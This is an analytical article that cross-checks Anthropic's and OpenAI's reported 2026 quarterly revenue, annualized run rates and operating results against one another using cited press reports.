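Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. This was the first time in the table that the dollar increase shrank from one quarter to the next, and price cuts were part of the reason. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, the same usage would have produced growth of 52% instead of 47%. But customers might have used Claude less at the old prices, so the true effect was probably smaller.

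Mowshowitz also blames customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on September 4, less than four weeks before the quarter ended, so Astra can't explain much of the slowdown.

### Does the July run rate fit?

A run rate of $65 billion works out to about $5.42 billion for July, about 4% below Anthropic's third-quarter average of $5.65 billion a month. July should be below that average because it was the first month of a quarter in which revenue was rising.

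The rest of the quarter allows a stricter test. If July brought in $5.42 billion, August and September together brought in $11.54 billion. Anthropic's run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September implies revenue of about $5.92 billion for that month, which leaves $5.62 billion for August. August's revenue times 12 is between $67 billion and $68 billion, so the run rate rises steadily from $65 billion in July to $71 billion in September.

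July's run rate could not have been very different without implying an unusual swing in revenue within the quarter. If it had been $55 billion, July's revenue would have been $4.58 billion, and August would have needed about $6.45 billion to reach the quarter's total. The run rate would then have jumped to $77 billion in August and dropped to $71 billion in September, and nothing else in the record suggests such a rise and fall that summer.

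July's run rate was between about $61 billion and $66 billion, assuming only that revenue didn't fall from one month to the next. September's $5.92 billion leaves $11.04 billion for July and August. July can't have had more than half of that, or August would have been lower than July. It must have had at least $5.12 billion, or August would have been higher than September. The "more than $65 billion" reported by Bloomberg's sources is near the top of this range, so the true number can't have been much higher.

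Dividing by 12 is a slight simplification, because Anthropic annualizes usage fees by multiplying four weeks of them by 13. If usage fees were 80% of its revenue, a run rate of $65 billion would mean about $5.51 billion for a 31-day July, and $71 billion would mean about $5.87 billion for September. August would then be $5.58 billion, only slightly more than July. This calculation makes a July run rate well above $65 billion even less likely.

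Second-quarter revenue also fits the announced run rate, though less closely. Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion in May, or $3.92 billion a month. The May and July figures imply growth of about 18% a month. At that rate, revenue would have been $3.32 billion in April and $4.62 billion in June, for a total of $11.86 billion for the quarter. Anthropic booked $11.555 billion, about 3% less. The most likely reason for the difference is that the $47 billion reflects revenue late in May, when it was already above the month's average.

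### Why four times a quarter is less than the run rate

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, about $3 billion less than its run rate at the end of that quarter. The first figure reflects the quarter's average pace, which is roughly that of mid-August, while the run rate covers four weeks centered on mid-September.

The two dates are a month apart, and Anthropic's run rate grew about 4.5% a month between the end of July and the end of September. Adding 4.5% to $67.8 billion gives $70.9 billion, so one month of growth accounts for almost all of the difference.

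The difference was much larger in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was growing faster.

| Quarter | Revenue × 4 | Run rate near the end of the quarter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $8.2 billion | about $9 billion | 9% |
| January–March 2026 | $18.9 billion | more than $30 billion (April 6) | 37% |
| July–September 2026 | $67.8 billion | about $71 billion | 4% |

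In August, The Next Web found a $19 billion gap between Anthropic's July run rate and four times its second-quarter revenue. Anthropic gave no run rate for the end of June, but the same reasoning explains the gap. Four times second-quarter revenue is about $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in May, the middle month of the quarter, so nearly all of the gap is growth between May and July.

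Booked revenue also removes most of the doubt about the $30 billion run rate in April. If the run rate grew by a steady percentage between the figures reported from the end of December to April 6, it was about $12.4 billion at the end of January, $17.5 billion at the end of February and $27.5 billion at the end of March. Dividing each by 12 and adding the results gives $4.78 billion for the quarter. Anthropic booked $4.731 billion, 1% less. If the April figure had been heavily inflated, this estimate would have been much further from booked revenue.

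### OpenAI's revenue beside Anthropic's

OpenAI's revenue tripled from a year earlier to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion. Growth sped up in the third quarter, when revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion as demand grew for OpenAI's newer models and business products, according to The Information's November article *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. VKTR puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion.

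| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion | 0.35 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $5.7 billion | 0.83 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion | 1.72 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | 1.70 |
| January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | about $22.4 billion | 1.48 |

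Anthropic first booked more revenue than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. This agrees with the run rates, which put Anthropic ahead from late March. Its lead in the last week or so of the first quarter was too short to make up for January and February, when OpenAI was far ahead.

Both companies' revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, so Anthropic's lead stayed about the same in relative terms but widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, describes OpenAI as having regained momentum while Anthropic slowed. That is a fair account of the growth rates, but Anthropic's slower growth started from a much larger base.

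When newspapers began describing Anthropic as the larger company in August, OpenAI had probably still taken in more revenue over the latest 12 months on record. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was 2.6 times the year-earlier figure, according to 孙, so it had about $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If its revenue rose every quarter, it took in between $3.8 billion and $5.7 billion in the fourth quarter. That puts its total for the 12 months to June 2026 between $20 billion and $22 billion, compared with $19.7 billion for Anthropic.

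By the end of September, Anthropic had booked more revenue over the previous 12 months than OpenAI, with $35.3 billion compared to between $26 billion and $28 billion. Anthropic is also almost certain to have the higher total for calendar 2026. Its October run rate of about $81 billion implies roughly $6.75 billion for that month, bringing its total since January to $40 billion. That is already more than the roughly $35 billion OpenAI will book for the full year if its run rate stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter.

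OpenAI's booked revenue can also be used to check estimates of its run rate. The estimate of $35 billion for the end of July assumed steady growth to $50 billion at the end of September. With that growth, OpenAI would have booked about $10.6 billion in the quarter, some 6% more than the reported $10 billion. Lowering every month's figure by the same proportion gives a run rate of about $33 billion for July and about $47 billion for September, which fits the description "approaching $50 billion". Anthropic's lead in July would then have been $32 billion.

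The September report of almost $70 billion fits booked revenue much worse. A run rate that grew 70% over the quarter and ended at $68 billion would have produced about $14.4 billion of revenue. The $68 billion can't have measured the revenue OpenAI records, though it could have been an attempt to include partners' sales at full price.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

OpenAI publishes no accounts, and its figures reach the public through leaks. The first-quarter figure comes from OpenAI shareholder documents that The Information obtained. The Wall Street Journal reported what OpenAI told investors about the second quarter. For the third quarter, The Straits Times cites one anonymous person who described a November 10 call with investors. OpenAI declined to comment.

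The $10 billion figure is more believable than it would be if it came only from a single anonymous source. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the Journal saw documents on the quarter's results. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also told Yahoo Finance on the record that business revenue had doubled from the second quarter, consumer revenue had grown 20%, and each now provided about half of the total, according to 孙.

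Friar's statement is enough to check the growth rate. If each half was $5 billion in the third quarter, second-quarter revenue was $2.5 billion from business and about $4.2 billion from consumers, which matches the $6.7 billion total the Journal had reported. Her numbers are rounded and don't prove the dollar amounts, since any total that grew by half would fit them. But they make a large error in either leaked total unlikely, because the other total would have to be off by about the same percentage.

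Bloomberg's source said revenue had nearly tripled over a year, while The Information reported a 2.6-fold increase. The difference changes the estimate for 2025 by a few hundred million dollars and does not affect the 2026 comparison.

The difference between gross and net accounting still affects booked revenue. Dina and The Straits Times both note that the two companies count revenue differently.

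Anthropic paid its sales partners $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026, a figure that is known fairly well. Subtracting those fees from its $16.286 billion in revenue leaves about $13.5 billion, only about $1 billion more than OpenAI's $12.4 billion. Even if Anthropic paid all of the fees in the second quarter, it had about $8.8 billion left for that quarter, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The second quarter is therefore still the first in which Anthropic was ahead.

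Deducting the partners' share at the same 17% of revenue reduces Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to about $14.1 billion and its lead over OpenAI to $4 billion. The share would have to be 41% to eliminate the lead. Also subtracting a rough estimate of the cost of running Claude for the partners' customers raises the deduction to about 30%. That leaves Anthropic with $11.9 billion, still more than OpenAI's revenue. The same 30% deduction made the two companies' run rates about equal at the end of September. The quarterly result is different because much of OpenAI's growth came in the final weeks.

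Raising OpenAI's figure instead of lowering Anthropic's gives a similar result. If the $70 billion was a gross figure, applying the same gross-to-net ratio puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $14 billion, about $3 billion less than Anthropic booked.

### Revenue and profit

More revenue doesn't necessarily mean more profit, because serving more usage also costs money. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, yet it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo, the company attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive computing power under short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. OpenAI's revenue grew by half over the same period, but its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of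 revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) derives the dollar figure from the margins in the Journal's report. The adjusted loss apparently excludes stock pay, since OpenAI's second-quarter loss was $12.3 billion with stock pay included. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion, which excludes both stock pay and the donation charges. By this measure, Anthropic's third-quarter result was about $13 billion better than OpenAI's, almost twice the $7 billion difference in their revenue.
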